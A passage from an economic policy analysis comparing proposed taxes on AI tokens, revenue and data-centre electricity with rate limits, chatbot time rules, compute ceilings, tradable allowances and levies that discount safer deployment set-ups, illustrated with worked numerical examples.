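| McMorrow | Companies' AI use; a fraction of a cent per token | Worker protection | Campaign plan |
| IPPR | Tokens; no rate given | Public revenue | Think-tank report |
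| Warren | Data-centre energy; more for larger centres | Workers and household energy costs | Proposal |
| Schatz | AI companies' revenue; rising rates | Hiring displaced workers | Draft bill |
| Wyden | Data-centre gross receipts | Mainly displaced workers | Discussion draft |
| Salinas | Data-centre electricity; 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Public lands, housing, clean-up and infrastructure | Bill introduced |
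| Casar | Value of tokens or AI revenue; from 2% or 3% | Public jobs | Bill in committee |

Cuban expects his tax to raise up to $10 billion a year. At the full rate of 50 cents per million tokens, raising $10 billion would require taxing 20,000 trillion tokens a year, about 1.7 times the rate at which Google was processing them in July 2025. That seems possible given how fast use is growing, though Google's figure covers the whole world.

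A tax on AI companies isn't always a usage levy. Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would take a one-time 50% stake in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The bill describes this charge as an excise tax on AI activity, but selling fewer tokens afterwards wouldn't reduce what the companies owe.

### The AI Tax and Work Protection Act

Casar's bill, H.R. 10044, has the most detailed design. The official record, U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), shows that he introduced it on 6 August 2026 and that it went to two House committees. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

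The bill would tax the value of tokens rather than their number, although the record describes it as a tax on "token usage". According to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by a bill-tracking service, a company that develops a large model or sells access to it would pay the larger of 2% of the market value of the tokens processed and 3% of what it received for AI services, including some dealings with related companies. These rates would rise if unemployment went above 5%, on a measure that includes people who have stopped looking because they think there is no work for them.

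Casar explained the double calculation in a New York Times interview that TaxProf Blog excerpted. If the government taxed only tokens, he said, companies could game the system by changing the definition of a token. The revenue calculation would usually determine the tax owed. A company that sold $10 billion of tokens at their market value would owe $200 million under the token calculation and $300 million under the revenue calculation. The token calculation produces the larger figure only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue, which could happen at a company that gives much of its service away. If the company in this example also gave away $10 billion of tokens, it would owe $400 million.

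Under a separate rule for models that anyone can download, the company that runs the model would pay only if it used the model to reduce workforce costs, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), a press release from Casar's office.

All the money would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration, which would pay for jobs in fields such as child care, housing and infrastructure. A 3% tax on $100 billion of AI sales would raise $3 billion, enough for 40,000 jobs at $75,000 each. Serena Booth, a Brown University computer scientist quoted in the press release, argues that the tax will raise little if predictions of mass job losses prove wrong. But companies could still sell a great deal of AI to people who keep their jobs, and they would owe tax on all of those sales.

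### Raising money and correcting harm

Most of these plans aim to raise money, often for displaced workers. According to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), legislators are looking for a new source of revenue because about three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax.

The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood have a formula, which Irwin and colleagues reproduce, for the most that taxes on labour can raise as a share of national income:

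maximum share = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly the taxable labour base responds to taxation. If ε is 0.5 and capital takes 40% of income, the ceiling is about 46% of national income. It drops to 26% if capital takes 70%, and to less than 10% if capital takes 90%. A government that expected a rise like this in capital's share would want a tax that grew with AI.

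To set a rate that raises money, a government works out how much it needs and how much use will remain after the tax. If the charge is meant to correct harm, the government has to estimate the damage done by one more token, computation or kilowatt-hour.

Salinas's rate of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour would need to be about seven times as high to correct for the climate damage from average American electricity. American power stations emit on average about 0.37 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. The US Environmental Protection Agency's central estimate, published in 2023, is $190 of damage per tonne, which comes to about 7 cents per kilowatt-hour before counting any strain on the grid. A corrective tax should also be much lower for a data centre that built its own wind farm, but under a flat rate that data centre would still owe the full cent.

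The two kinds of rate should also change for different reasons. A corrective rate should halve if cleaner power halves the damage from each kilowatt-hour, even if the government still needs the money just as much. The rates in H.R. 10044 would rise if unemployment doubled, although a million tokens would do no more damage to the grid than before. A corrective tax can succeed and raise nothing if companies eliminate the harm, which would leave a jobs programme that depended on the tax without money.

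Casar wants his tax to slow job losses as well as pay for new jobs. Economists don't usually count a lost job as an external harm when a cheaper method replaces a worker, because customers may gain more than the worker loses. Faivre and Cen cite Falk and Tsoukalas, who argue that layoffs can cause an external harm because a firm ignores the sales other firms lose when the people it lays off have less to spend. Even if this is right, a tax on tokens is a poor way to correct the harm, because it charges the same for a token that replaces a worker as for one that helps a worker do the job.

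### Taxing only final use

Korinek and Lockwood argue in a 2026 Brookings article that governments should tax the final consumption of AI services and not the capital that produces them. A token tax on final users fits this principle. Irwin and colleagues accept the argument, so their token tax exempts sales between businesses.

A tax on a business's inputs can make it choose a wasteful way of working. Suppose a firm can prepare a set of accounts with $100 of AI or with $105 of ordinary software. Without a tax, it chooses the AI. If a 10% levy raises the cost of the AI to $110, the firm switches to the software. The accounts cost $5 more to produce, and the government collects nothing from the levy. Governments with a value-added tax avoid this problem by refunding the tax businesses pay on their inputs, so that it falls on the final customer.

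The argument for exempting businesses is strong when the aim is to raise money, but it fails if running the AI harms other people. Suppose a firm can use $100 of AI or $105 of software for the same job, and the AI also does $8 of damage to others. The AI's real cost is then $108, so the software is the better choice. An $8 levy on the AI would lead the firm to choose the software. If the firm were exempt, it would still choose the AI and cause the damage.

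The exemption could also leave untaxed most of the use that a corrective tax needs to cover. The software firm and the translator in the earlier example are both businesses. If they were exempt, their 100 million tokens a month would not be taxed, and the $200 of harm would continue.

H.R. 10044 would tax business use of AI. The New York Times interviewer raised the economists' objection with Casar, asking why he would tax an input instead of raising corporate taxes. He replied that AI use would grow as unemployment grew, so the tax would tie the solution to the problem, whereas corporate profits might have nothing to do with AI. This is a fair reason to expect revenue to rise when the government needs it, but it doesn't address the concern that the tax could lead firms to switch to worse software.

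### Innovation, neutrality and foreign competition

Critics say a levy would discourage innovation. Irwin and colleagues take this seriously, citing research by Akcigit and colleagues that found taxes influence where inventors choose to live. They would exempt small companies and phase the tax in once AI profits became very large. They also suggest that governments could wait until AI had begun to transform economic growth, in response to the objection that a tax would stop cheaper AI from spreading through the economy. Waiting makes sense for a tax that would replace lost revenue, but less sense for a tax on strain to the power grid, because people are already paying for that strain.

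Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* objects that AI sometimes replaces workers and sometimes makes them more useful, and that nobody can predict well which it will do. This is a good argument against taxing computation to protect jobs, because the tax would also fall on workers whom AI helps. It is a weak argument against a tax on electricity, because a data centre uses the same power whether AI replaces workers or helps them.

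A neutral tax system doesn't favour one way of doing a job over another. Bill Gates, who supports taxing tokens and robots, says the present system encourages employers to replace people with machines. The Tax Foundation replies that the tax code doesn't favour automation, because firms can deduct all of their workers' pay from taxable profits but not always the full cost of equipment. However, employers also owe payroll tax on wages and none on tokens. Each side can be right about its own part of the tax system, and whether the system as a whole favours automation depends on the firm and the equipment.

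If AI has a tax advantage, a government could remove it by changing payroll taxes or the rules for deducting equipment, without a new tax on tokens. Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution favour a broader reform of taxes on capital. According to Leddy, they argue that a specific AI tax would slow the adoption of AI and might not raise enough to deal with the national debt.

The case for acting now also depends on forecasts that vary widely. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* cites a Windfall Trust report that put the worst case at a 15% fall in developed countries' tax revenue, while Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation says that AI has so far made employees more productive rather than replacing them. A corrective tax requires an estimate of present harm rather than a correct forecast. If the estimate is good, the tax makes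 competition more neutral by charging AI for a cost that others now pay.

Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defence company Anduril, warned that Cuban's tax would send customers to AI services abroad. A tax based on the customer's location would avoid much of this, because a Chinese company selling to an American would owe the same as an American company. Irwin and colleagues favour that approach partly because it would bring revenue to countries with no AI companies. Collecting the tax from foreign providers may still be difficult, and some customers would look for ways around it.

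A tax on customers can also put them at a disadvantage. The IPPR report, as quoted by The National, warns that if Britain acted alone, its service firms would pay a tax that their foreign rivals didn't. Exempting business use would solve that, but the tax would then have no effect on business use.

A tax on data-centre electricity, by contrast, applies where the machines are, so a company can avoid it by running the model elsewhere. If electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and makes up a tenth of the cost of running a model, Salinas's extra cent raises that cost by 1.25%. This seems unlikely to send many data centres overseas by itself, though a company choosing between neighbouring states might well take it into account. A 7-cent tax would raise the cost by almost 9%, giving companies a much stronger reason to move.

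Governments may also face retaliation. When European countries taxed the revenue of large digital companies, many of them American, the United States threatened tariffs. Irwin and colleagues propose that a group of countries adopt a token tax together, since it would be harder to punish all of them than one. They cite as precedents the EU's privacy law and the AI Act, which the EU passed despite American opposition. But those laws regulate what companies do, and a tax that takes money mainly from American companies may provoke a stronger response.

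## How rate limits and caps on running work

A limit caps how much customers can run an AI system, whereas a levy puts a price on running it and lets them choose the amount. Customers who reach a limit lose whatever further runs would have been worth to them. Companies and governments have adopted or proposed four main kinds of limit, which differ in what they count.

| Limit | What it counts | Who enforces it | Main weak point |
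|---|---|---|---|
| API rate limit | One customer's requests, tokens or spending in a given time | The AI company | The company can raise it at will |
| Time limit or reminder | Hours of continuous conversation | Regulators and courts | Users can ignore a reminder or switch apps |
| Ceiling on computing speed | FLOP per second for one system | Governments, through data centres and chips | The law has to define one system |
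| Tradable allowances | Electricity or computation in a year | A government agency | The total can grow if allowances grow with output |

### The rate limits that AI companies set

Once a customer reaches an API rate limit, the company's servers refuse its requests until enough time has passed. OpenAI's limits depend on how much credit a customer has bought in total, according to *Rate limits*, its guide for business customers. A customer that has bought $5 of credit can run 1 million tokens a minute through GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. The limit rises to 4 million tokens after $100 of purchases and to 40 million after $500. Each of these purchase tiers also has a monthly ceiling on use, from $500 in the lowest paid tier to $200,000 in the highest.

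The monthly spending cap limits total use far more than the per-minute limit does. At $4 per million tokens, $200,000 buys 50 billion tokens, and a customer using 40 million a minute would run out in about 21 hours. The per-minute limit mainly protects the servers from sudden surges in demand. OpenAI says it uses rate limits to prevent abuse, share capacity fairly among customers and manage the load on its machines. Of these reasons, only preventing abuse relates to harm to outsiders.

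Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes a similar system, with monthly spending caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000. New customers may start with lower limits until they have built up a history, which Anthropic says helps it prevent fraud and abuse. Its largest customers negotiate their own terms and have no monthly cap. Google limits what customers can spend on its Gemini models in any ten minutes, from $10 in the lowest paid tier to $200 in the highest.

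These quotas rise mainly with payment, and only occasionally with proof of the customer's identity. The closest example of the latter is in a reply to Prepmind_AI on Google's developer forum, in the thread *Gemini API blocked because AI Studio identity verification is pending (Hackathon Deadline)*. A customer whose identity check was still pending could not spend prepaid credit, and had to use either the free tier's limits or an account that had already passed the check. OpenAI separates access to a model from the quota for running it, and its identity checks govern access. It offers higher limits to newsrooms and similar organisations that pass a review, but these are for checking whether images and recordings came from an AI, not for running a language model.

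A company's token limit may not count every token. Anthropic's standard input limits exclude text stored from an earlier request. A customer with a limit of 2 million tokens a minute can therefore process 10 million if 80% of them are stored text. A government that copied the 2 million figure into law would also have to copy the counting rule to set the same limit.

Companies can also change their limits whenever they like. In September 2025, OpenAI raised the limit for GPT-5's lowest paid tier from 30,000 tokens a minute to 500,000 (Willison 2025, *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini rate limit updates*). In September 2026, OpenAI still required a customer to have paid $1,000 before it would allow $200,000 of use a month, but by November it had lowered that requirement to $500. A company that earns money on each token has good reason to raise its limits as soon as it has the hardware, even if the extra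 use harms other people.

### Why a limit per customer doesn't cap the total

If each of n customers can run at most L tokens a month, together they can run at most n × L. With 1,000 customers and a limit of 50 million tokens each, the maximum is 50 billion tokens a month. If the company has 3,000 customers a year later, the maximum rises to 150 billion without any customer exceeding the limit.

A customer can also get around a limit by opening more accounts or buying through subsidiaries. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* makes this harder, because one person can verify only one account or organisation and may lose access by trying to verify more. But the check doesn't stop a customer from buying elsewhere. Cable (2026), in *OpenAI API Rate Limits*, advises businesses that reach OpenAI's limit to send the same request to Microsoft's Azure cloud, which runs the same models and counts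 their use separately. The advice is partly an advertisement, because Cable was writing for Respan, which sells software for switching suppliers in this way, but it shows that one supplier's limit can do little to constrain a customer that has a second supplier.

A limit per customer can work if the harm comes from one person's heavy use, such as dependence on a chatbot, where the number of other users hardly matters. But most of the harms a government might want to tax, such as strain on the power grid, depend on total use.

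### Reminders and time limits for companion chatbots

A companion chatbot plays the part of a friend, partner or relative. China, New York and California all have rules that depend on how long a person talks to one.

China's rules for AI companion services took effect on 15 July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they cover services that imitate a human personality to maintain an emotional relationship with the user, but not customer service, work assistants or educational tools. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must remind them that the content comes from an AI, and also remind them of the time spent for every two consecutive hours of use. Children can use only a special mode with time limits and parental controls, and providers may not offer them virtual partners or family members.

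New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires the provider to tell every user that they are not talking to a human, at the start of the conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, also sets a three-hour interval, but only for users the provider knows to be minors. Its message must say that the chatbot isn't human and suggest a break.

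Of these rules, only the Chinese mode for children limits use. An adult in any of the three places can dismiss the reminder and carry on. Reminders therefore take nothing away from people who value the conversation, but they reduce use only if people choose to stop. People can also avoid a rule about continuous use by moving to another app after an hour and fifty minutes, because the second provider doesn't know how long they have already been talking.

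The penalties differ too. New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day, and Californians harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Latham & Watkins puts most of the Chinese fines at roughly $1,500 to $15,000, rising to $30,000 if a violation endangers someone's life or health and causes harm. The Chinese authorities can also order a company to stop the service, which is probably a bigger threat to a large company than the fines.

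Hours seem a better unit than tokens for measuring how absorbed a user is, because a slow typist may be just as absorbed as a fast one but would use fewer tokens in the same evening.

### A ceiling on computing speed

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, proposes a legal ceiling of a very different size in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Governments would ban running any AI system faster than about 10^20 FLOP per second and would also cap the training of any model at about 10^27 FLOP. The aim is to stop companies from building systems that outperform people at nearly everything and that nobody can control. A cap on training alone might not achieve this because, as Ansari argues, a model can make up for less training by using more computation to answer. Aguirre would enforce the limits partly through security features in the chips. No government has adopted these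 limits.

Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision that AI models often use. At that speed, the ceiling allows roughly 100,000 chips. But *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) uses a rating of 1.3 × 10^14 for the same chip, which leaves out the specialised circuits that perform most AI calculations. At that rating, the ceiling would allow about 750,000. The law would have to specify which rating to use.

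The law would also have to define what counts as one system. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that OpenAI was answering 2.5 billion prompts a day, at about 8 × 10^14 FLOP each. That is an average of 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP per second, or about a quarter of the ceiling. The estimate rests on figures from 2025, and newer models that reason at length use much more computation per answer. If the law counted all running copies of a model together, a popular but harmless service might eventually reach the ceiling. Counting each copy separately would let a company put thousands of copies to work on one project without any of them approaching the ceiling.

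A ceiling on speed also does not limit total use. One system running at 10^20 FLOP per second for a year would perform about 3 × 10^27 operations, three times Aguirre's training cap, and a company could run a second system alongside it. This may be acceptable for Aguirre's purpose, since he is worried about what a single system can do, but the ceiling would not work as a limit on electricity use. As with training thresholds, governments would have to keep lowering the ceiling as methods improved.

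### Tradable allowances

In a cap-and-trade system, a government limits the total amount of an activity, divides that amount into allowances, and lets firms trade them. Suppose two AI companies each use 50 megawatts to run their models, and the government issues 80 megawatts of allowances. Together they must cut 20 megawatts, but either company can make the cut. If one can save 20 megawatts cheaply and the other can't, the first can make the whole cut and sell its spare allowances to the second.

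Bornstein and Bedi propose such a system for AI. They would apply it to running models for customers but not to training, because they think a cap on training would damage research. Companies above some level of computation would receive allowances each year, which they could use, sell or save. Companies that exceeded their allowances would pay a heavy penalty. The allowances would be free because Bornstein and Bedi fear that charging for them would drive companies abroad.

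They work out the effect with a simple model. A company that performs x FLOP a year pays a for each one and gets better results from running more, with diminishing returns. A number k describes how quickly the returns diminish. Without any scheme, the company's best choice is

x = (k / a)^(1/(k+1))

If an allowance for one FLOP sells for b, the best choice becomes

x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

This is always smaller. If k is 1 and the allowance costs as much as the computation, use falls by 29%. The number of free allowances a company receives does not appear in the formula, because each extra FLOP costs the company the same amount whether it has to buy an allowance or use a spare one it could have sold.

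Bornstein and Bedi say that companies would "provably" use fewer FLOP under their system. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the price of an allowance is above zero. If the government issued more allowances than companies wanted, the price would be zero and companies would use as many FLOP as before. Their graphs plot the same equations and contain no data from real companies.

The way the government shares out the allowances raises a more serious problem. Under grandfathering, each company gets a fraction of what it used in the past. If the fraction is 0.9 and two companies used 50 megawatts each, they get 45 each, and the total stays at 90 whatever they do next. Bornstein and Bedi prefer benchmarking, with the formula

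A = O × B × C

A company's allowances (A) depend on its output (O), a benchmark (B) and an adjustment (C). For AI, output is the number of FLOP the company uses, and the benchmark is the electricity each FLOP should need. The adjustment might, for example, favour a company with hydroelectric power. In an example with two companies, if one doubles its computation, its allowances also double, and the total for both rises from 90 to 135 megawatts.

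Despite its name, the scheme has no fixed cap. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall as companies become more efficient. But if the industry's computation doubles in a year, the benchmark has to halve that year just to keep total allowances the same.

Benchmarking can also undo the 29% reduction. If allowances follow current use, a company that exactly meets the benchmark receives one allowance for every one it uses, so an extra FLOP costs a again and the company runs as much as it would without the scheme. A company that beats the benchmark receives more allowances than it uses, so it has a reason to run more than it would without the scheme. Basing allowances on a rolling average of past use, as the EU's carbon market does, delays this reward but doesn't remove it.

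### Intensity standards as a tax and a subsidy

An intensity standard, which limits average harm or energy per unit of output, works in the same way. If firms can trade, those above the standard buy credits from those below it. A firm that uses E kilowatt-hours to produce Q million tokens, under a standard of s kilowatt-hours per million tokens and with a credit price of p per kilowatt-hour, pays

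p × (E − sQ) = pE − psQ

The first part, pE, is a tax on electricity. The second part is a subsidy for producing tokens, worth ps for every million.

Stephen Holland, Jonathan Hughes and Christopher Knittel worked out what this means for petrol and ethanol in *Greenhouse Gas Reductions under Low Carbon Fuel Standards?* (2009). A low-carbon fuel standard limits the average carbon in each unit of fuel energy. Sellers can meet it by selling less petrol or more ethanol. The extra ethanol still causes some emissions, so an efficient policy would tax it, though less than petrol. The standard subsidises it instead, and total emissions can rise.

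The same thing could happen with AI models. Suppose a company runs 50 million tokens on a large model that uses 3 kilowatt-hours per million tokens, and 50 million on a small one that uses 1. It uses 200 kilowatt-hours in total, an average of 2 per million tokens. The government then sets a standard of 1.8. The company could comply by running the large model less, or by running another 25 million tokens on the small model, perhaps by adding AI summaries that users didn't request. The extra tokens would lower its average to 1.8 but raise its electricity use from 200 to 225 kilowatt-hours.

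A company would probably do some of each, so an increase is possible but far from certain. In Holland, Hughes and Knittel's simulations of a national fuel standard for the United States, emissions fell under a broad range of assumptions, though each tonne saved cost much more than under the cheapest policy. An intensity standard may still appeal to a government that wants efficient AI without discouraging people from using it, but it's a poor choice if the total needs to fall.

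### Choosing between a levy and a cap

If a government knew exactly what every run was worth and how much harm it did, it could set either the right levy or the right cap, and customers would end up running the same amount. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) examines which is better when the government has to choose before it knows the cost of cutting back. If the government misjudges that cost, a levy leads people to run more or less than it intended, while a cap keeps the amount fixed but makes them lose more or less valuable use than it expected.

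In Weitzman's simplest case, the expected advantage of a levy over a cap is

σ² × (c − m) / (2c²)

Here c is how fast the cost of giving up one more unit rises as people cut back, and m is how fast the harm from one more unit rises as people run more. The variance σ² measures how wrong the government is likely to be about the cost of cutting back. A positive result favours the levy, and a negative result favours the cap.

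Suppose the government expects customers to run 100 million tokens a month without a levy or cap, and expects each million they give up to cost them 10 cents more than the last. At 80 million tokens, the last million is worth $2 more to them than its price. That million also does $2 of harm, so the government can choose either a levy of $2 per million or a cap of 80 million. But every million tokens turns out to be worth either $1 more or $1 less than the government expected, with equal probability.

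In a month of high demand, customers who pay the levy run 90 million tokens, 10 million more than the cap would allow. In a month of low demand, they run 70 million, while customers under the cap run the full 80 million. Which policy is better depends on whether those 10 million tokens are worth more than the harm they do. The steep case in the table assumes that one more million tokens does $2 of harm at the cap, and that this amount rises by 20 cents with every million tokens run.

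| | Use under the levy | Use under the cap | Value of the 10 million tokens between them | Their harm, if always $2 per million | Their harm, if it rises steeply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High demand | 90 million | 80 million | $25 | $20 | $30 |
| Low demand | 70 million | 80 million | $15 | $20 | $10 |

When harm is always $2 per million, the levy does $5 better than the cap in both months. It allows the extra runs when they are worth more than their harm and prevents them when they aren't. When harm rises steeply, the levy does the opposite, and the cap does $5 better. The formula gives the same results. With σ² = 1 and c = 0.1, it equals 5 when m = 0 and −5 when m = 0.2.

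The size of the government's error matters a great deal for AI, because σ² multiplies the whole result. Few people could have predicted that Google's monthly tokens would rise about 50-fold in a year. A cap that officials set a year in advance could easily turn out far too strict, or so loose that it had no effect. Uncertainty about the harm doesn't normally affect the choice between a levy and a cap, since both lead to the same use on average if they are based on the same wrong estimate. But if the harm tends to be unusually high when people most want to run more, that favours a cap.

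Electricity use gives governments reason to use both a levy and a limit. Carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere over decades, so one month of AI use barely changes the damage that the next tonne does. A levy is the better instrument for this harm because it is nearly constant per kilowatt-hour. Strain on the grid varies much more. Another megawatt may harm nobody on a mild night, but it could contribute to a blackout on a very hot afternoon, so a government needs to limit how much power data centres draw during those hours. Texas passed a law in 2025 that requires large new users of electricity, including data centres, to be able to cut their demand in a grid emergency.

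The case for a cap is clearest when harm rises sharply above some level of use. Suppose that in the example above the local grid fails if customers run more than 85 million tokens in a month, and that each failure costs $1,000. Under the $2 levy, the grid would fail in every month of high demand, while the cap of 80 million would prevent every failure. A higher levy could prevent them too, but it would have to be at least $2.50, and officials who had underestimated demand would learn this only after the grid failed. The cap also needs a safety margin, because officials may not know exactly how much use causes a failure. And it has to apply to all customers together. If each of eight customers had a separate limit of 10 million tokens, a ninth customer could push the total above 80 million.

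## When uneven usage favours charging for use

Strain on a power grid depends on customers' total use of a model, regardless of how that use is divided among them. The division matters when each customer can pay for its own precaution, because the same precaution prevents far more harm when a heavy user takes it than when a light user does.

### A precaution that each customer pays for

Suppose 101 customers use a model that does $2 of harm to others per million tokens. A hundred of them use 1 million tokens a month each and one uses 900 million, so together they do $2,000 of harm a month. Each customer could halve the harm to $1 per million tokens by moving to a safer set-up, perhaps a separate computer from which the model's mistakes can't reach other people's systems. This costs each customer who moves $50 a month, however much they use the model.

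If the government requires the safer set-up, the 101 customers spend $5,050 a month and prevent $1,000 of harm. The light customers spend $5,000 of that but prevent only $100 of the harm.

Suppose instead that the government charges a levy equal to the harm, which is $2 per million tokens on the ordinary set-up and $1 on the safer one. A light customer would save $1 in levy by spending $50, so it stays as it is. The heavy customer would save $900, so it switches. The levy costs customers $50 in precautions and prevents $900 of harm. (These sums hold use fixed. Customers would probably also run the model somewhat less, which would prevent a little more.)

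The customers still owe $1,100 in levy, equal to the harm that remains. That is a real expense for them, but the government can spend the money or give it back. The $5,050 under the design rule pays for equipment and work that mostly achieve nothing.

In general, a customer should switch if

u × d > F

where u is the number of million tokens it runs, d is the harm that the safer set-up prevents per million, and F is the fixed cost of switching. Here the break-even is 50 million tokens a month. For a rule that covers all n customers, the net benefit is

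n × (average u × d − F)

so only average use matters. The average here is about 9.9 million tokens, far below the break-even, and the rule loses $4,050. The levy's net benefit adds up u × d − F for the customers above the break-even and leaves the others out.

The levy beats both a universal rule and no rule only when some customers are above the break-even and others are below it, so uneven use alone doesn't favour the levy. If the hundred light customers ran 60 million tokens each, the heavy customer would still run 15 times as much as any of them, but everyone would be above the break-even and a universal rule would do as well as the levy. If all 101 customers ran 9.9 million tokens each, nobody should switch, and the government could get the same set-ups by having no rule.

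A universal rule can also drive light customers away. A light customer that gains only $30 a month from the model after paying for its tokens will stop using it rather than spend $50, which loses $30 of value to avoid $2 of harm.

The government could avoid most of this by requiring the safer set-up only of customers that run more than 50 million tokens a month. In the example, this does exactly as well as the levy, and I suspect many regulators would find it easier to explain. But to choose the threshold, officials have to know how much it costs to switch, and that may vary between customers. Suppose the heavy customer has an old computer system and would have to spend $1,500 a month to switch. The threshold rule would make it spend $1,500 to prevent $900 of harm. Under the levy, it would keep the ordinary set-up and pay the extra $900. The government has to know how much harm each set-up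 does to set the levy, but it doesn't have to know the switching costs, because each customer can work out its own.

### Why the levy has to depend on the set-up

The levy in the example is lower for tokens that customers run on the safer set-up. Under a flat levy of $2 per million tokens, like the charge that Cuban proposes, the heavy customer would owe $1,800 on either set-up, so it would gain nothing by spending $50 to switch. It might run fewer tokens, but it would have no reason to run them more safely.

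| Policy | Customers that switch | Cost of switching | Harm prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer set-up for everyone | 101 | $5,050 | $1,000 | −$4,050 |
| Safer set-up above 50 million tokens | 1 | $50 | $900 | $850 |
| Flat levy of $2 per million | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Levy of $2, or $1 on the safer set-up | 1 | $50 | $900 | $850 |

A levy on kilowatt-hours to address strain on the grid already varies with the set-up, since a more efficient model uses less electricity per token. For most other harms, the government would have to publish rates with a discount for approved set-ups. Charging everyone $2 per million tokens and refunding $1 per million run on an approved set-up would have the same effect.

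The gap between the two rates determines who switches. With a gap of $1, the break-even is 50 million tokens. At 50 cents, it rises to 100 million, and a customer running 80 million won't spend $50 to prevent $80 of harm. At $2, it drops to 25 million, and a customer running 30 million will spend $50 to prevent $30 of harm. The level of the rates affects how much customers run, but not which set-up they choose. A government that was very unsure how much harm AI does could still lead customers to the right set-up, provided it knew how much harm the safer one prevents.

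Such a levy needs some of the same administration as a design rule. Somebody has to test the set-ups and decide which deserve the discount, and a customer might claim the discount with the safeguard switched off. But the government no longer has to decide which customers should adopt the safeguard.

### Safeguards that a developer builds once

Many AI safeguards have a single cost that is shared across all customers. For example, a developer trains a model once to refuse requests for help with a weapon, and every customer gets the result. For these safeguards, uneven use gives little reason to charge for use.

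Suppose the developer in the example could halve the harm per token for all customers by spending $600 a month. Customers run 1,000 million tokens in total, so the safeguard would prevent $1,000 of harm and be worth having, however evenly use was spread among them. A rule could require the safeguard. A levy that fell from $2 to $1 per million tokens could also make it profitable, because the developer would save $1,000 in levy. If customers paid the levy instead, they would be willing to pay up to $1 more per million tokens for the safer model, which would let the developer recover its costs. The rule and the levy would therefore lead to the same safeguard, though they would still affect total use differently.

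Differences in use between developers can also matter. Requiring the $600 safeguard of every developer would be good value for a model that runs 1,000 million tokens a month and poor value for one that runs 10 million. The frontier laws reduce this problem because they cover few developers, most of which sell a lot, and exempt smaller firms from many of the duties.

Other safeguards cost money each time the model runs. One example is a classifier, a program that screens requests and answers for dangerous content. In early 2025 Anthropic reported that its Constitutional Classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to run a model. If running the model without screening cost $4 per million tokens, screening would add about 95 cents, so it would be barely worth using if it prevented $1 of harm per million tokens. This would be true whether a customer ran 1 million tokens or 900 million.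 A newer version that Anthropic described in January 2026 added only about 1%, or 4 cents per million tokens.

Wrongful refusals also add a cost per request. The 2025 system refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic. If a million tokens contained 500 requests, about two more would be refused. If each refusal wasted 10 cents of somebody's time, the cost would be 20 cents per million tokens. A travel agent would probably get fewer wrongful refusals than a company that studies viruses, so this cost depends more on the kind of work a customer does than on the amount.

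Many safeguards have both a fixed cost and a cost c per million tokens. The break-even is then

F / (d − c)

If the safer set-up cost $50 a month plus 50 cents per million tokens, a customer would have to run 100 million tokens a month before switching was worthwhile. If c were larger than d, nobody should switch. If F were zero and c were below d, everybody should switch, so uneven use wouldn't matter.

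The fixed cost probably matters most for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and can often run programs or change files. A company that uses an agent may have to isolate it from the company's other computers, limit which passwords it can use and teach staff to supervise it.

| Safeguard | Who pays | What the cost depends on | Does uneven use among customers matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to refuse | Developer, though customers bear wrongful refusals | Mostly fixed, plus a cost per refusal | Hardly |
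| Testing before release | Developer | Fixed for each model | No |
| Protecting model weights | Developer | Mostly fixed | No |
| Screening requests and answers | Usually the developer | Amount of running | Hardly |
| Isolating an agent from other computers | Each customer | Mostly fixed | Yes |
| Staff approval of an agent's actions | Each customer | Number of actions | Only through the cost of setting it up |

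The frontier laws mostly deal with safeguards that developers build once. For those safeguards, uneven use among customers is a weak argument for replacing design rules with a levy, but a much better one against making every business that uses an agent install the same protections.

### Evidence from fuel taxes

An efficient car resembles the safer set-up because the buyer pays extra for it once, and it saves more fuel the further somebody drives it. In *Consumer Valuation of Fuel Costs and Tax Policy*, Grigolon, Reynaert and Verboven (2018) compared two ways of getting people to buy such cars, a fuel tax and a one-off product tax based on how much fuel the car needs per kilometre but not on how far the buyer drives.

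The 2017 version of the paper gives the details. The economists used data on sales of new cars between 1998 and 2011 in Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Britain. Most models came with a choice of engine. Diesel versions cost about 30% more than petrol ones but needed about 20% less fuel, and diesel itself was usually cheaper. By looking at which version people chose, the economists could estimate how much buyers cared about future fuel bills. In their model, a buyer acts as if a car cost

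purchase price + γ × ρ × (kilometres a year × litres per kilometre × price per litre)

The part in brackets is a year's fuel bill. The number ρ converts it into the value of all the fuel bills over the car's life, and is about 9.7 for a car that lasts 15 years at 6% interest. The number γ measures buyers' foresight, and is 1 if they take full account of future fuel costs and 0.5 if they count only half. The estimate was 0.91, so buyers would pay 91 cents more for a car for each euro of future fuel savings. The economists couldn't rule out a true value of 1.

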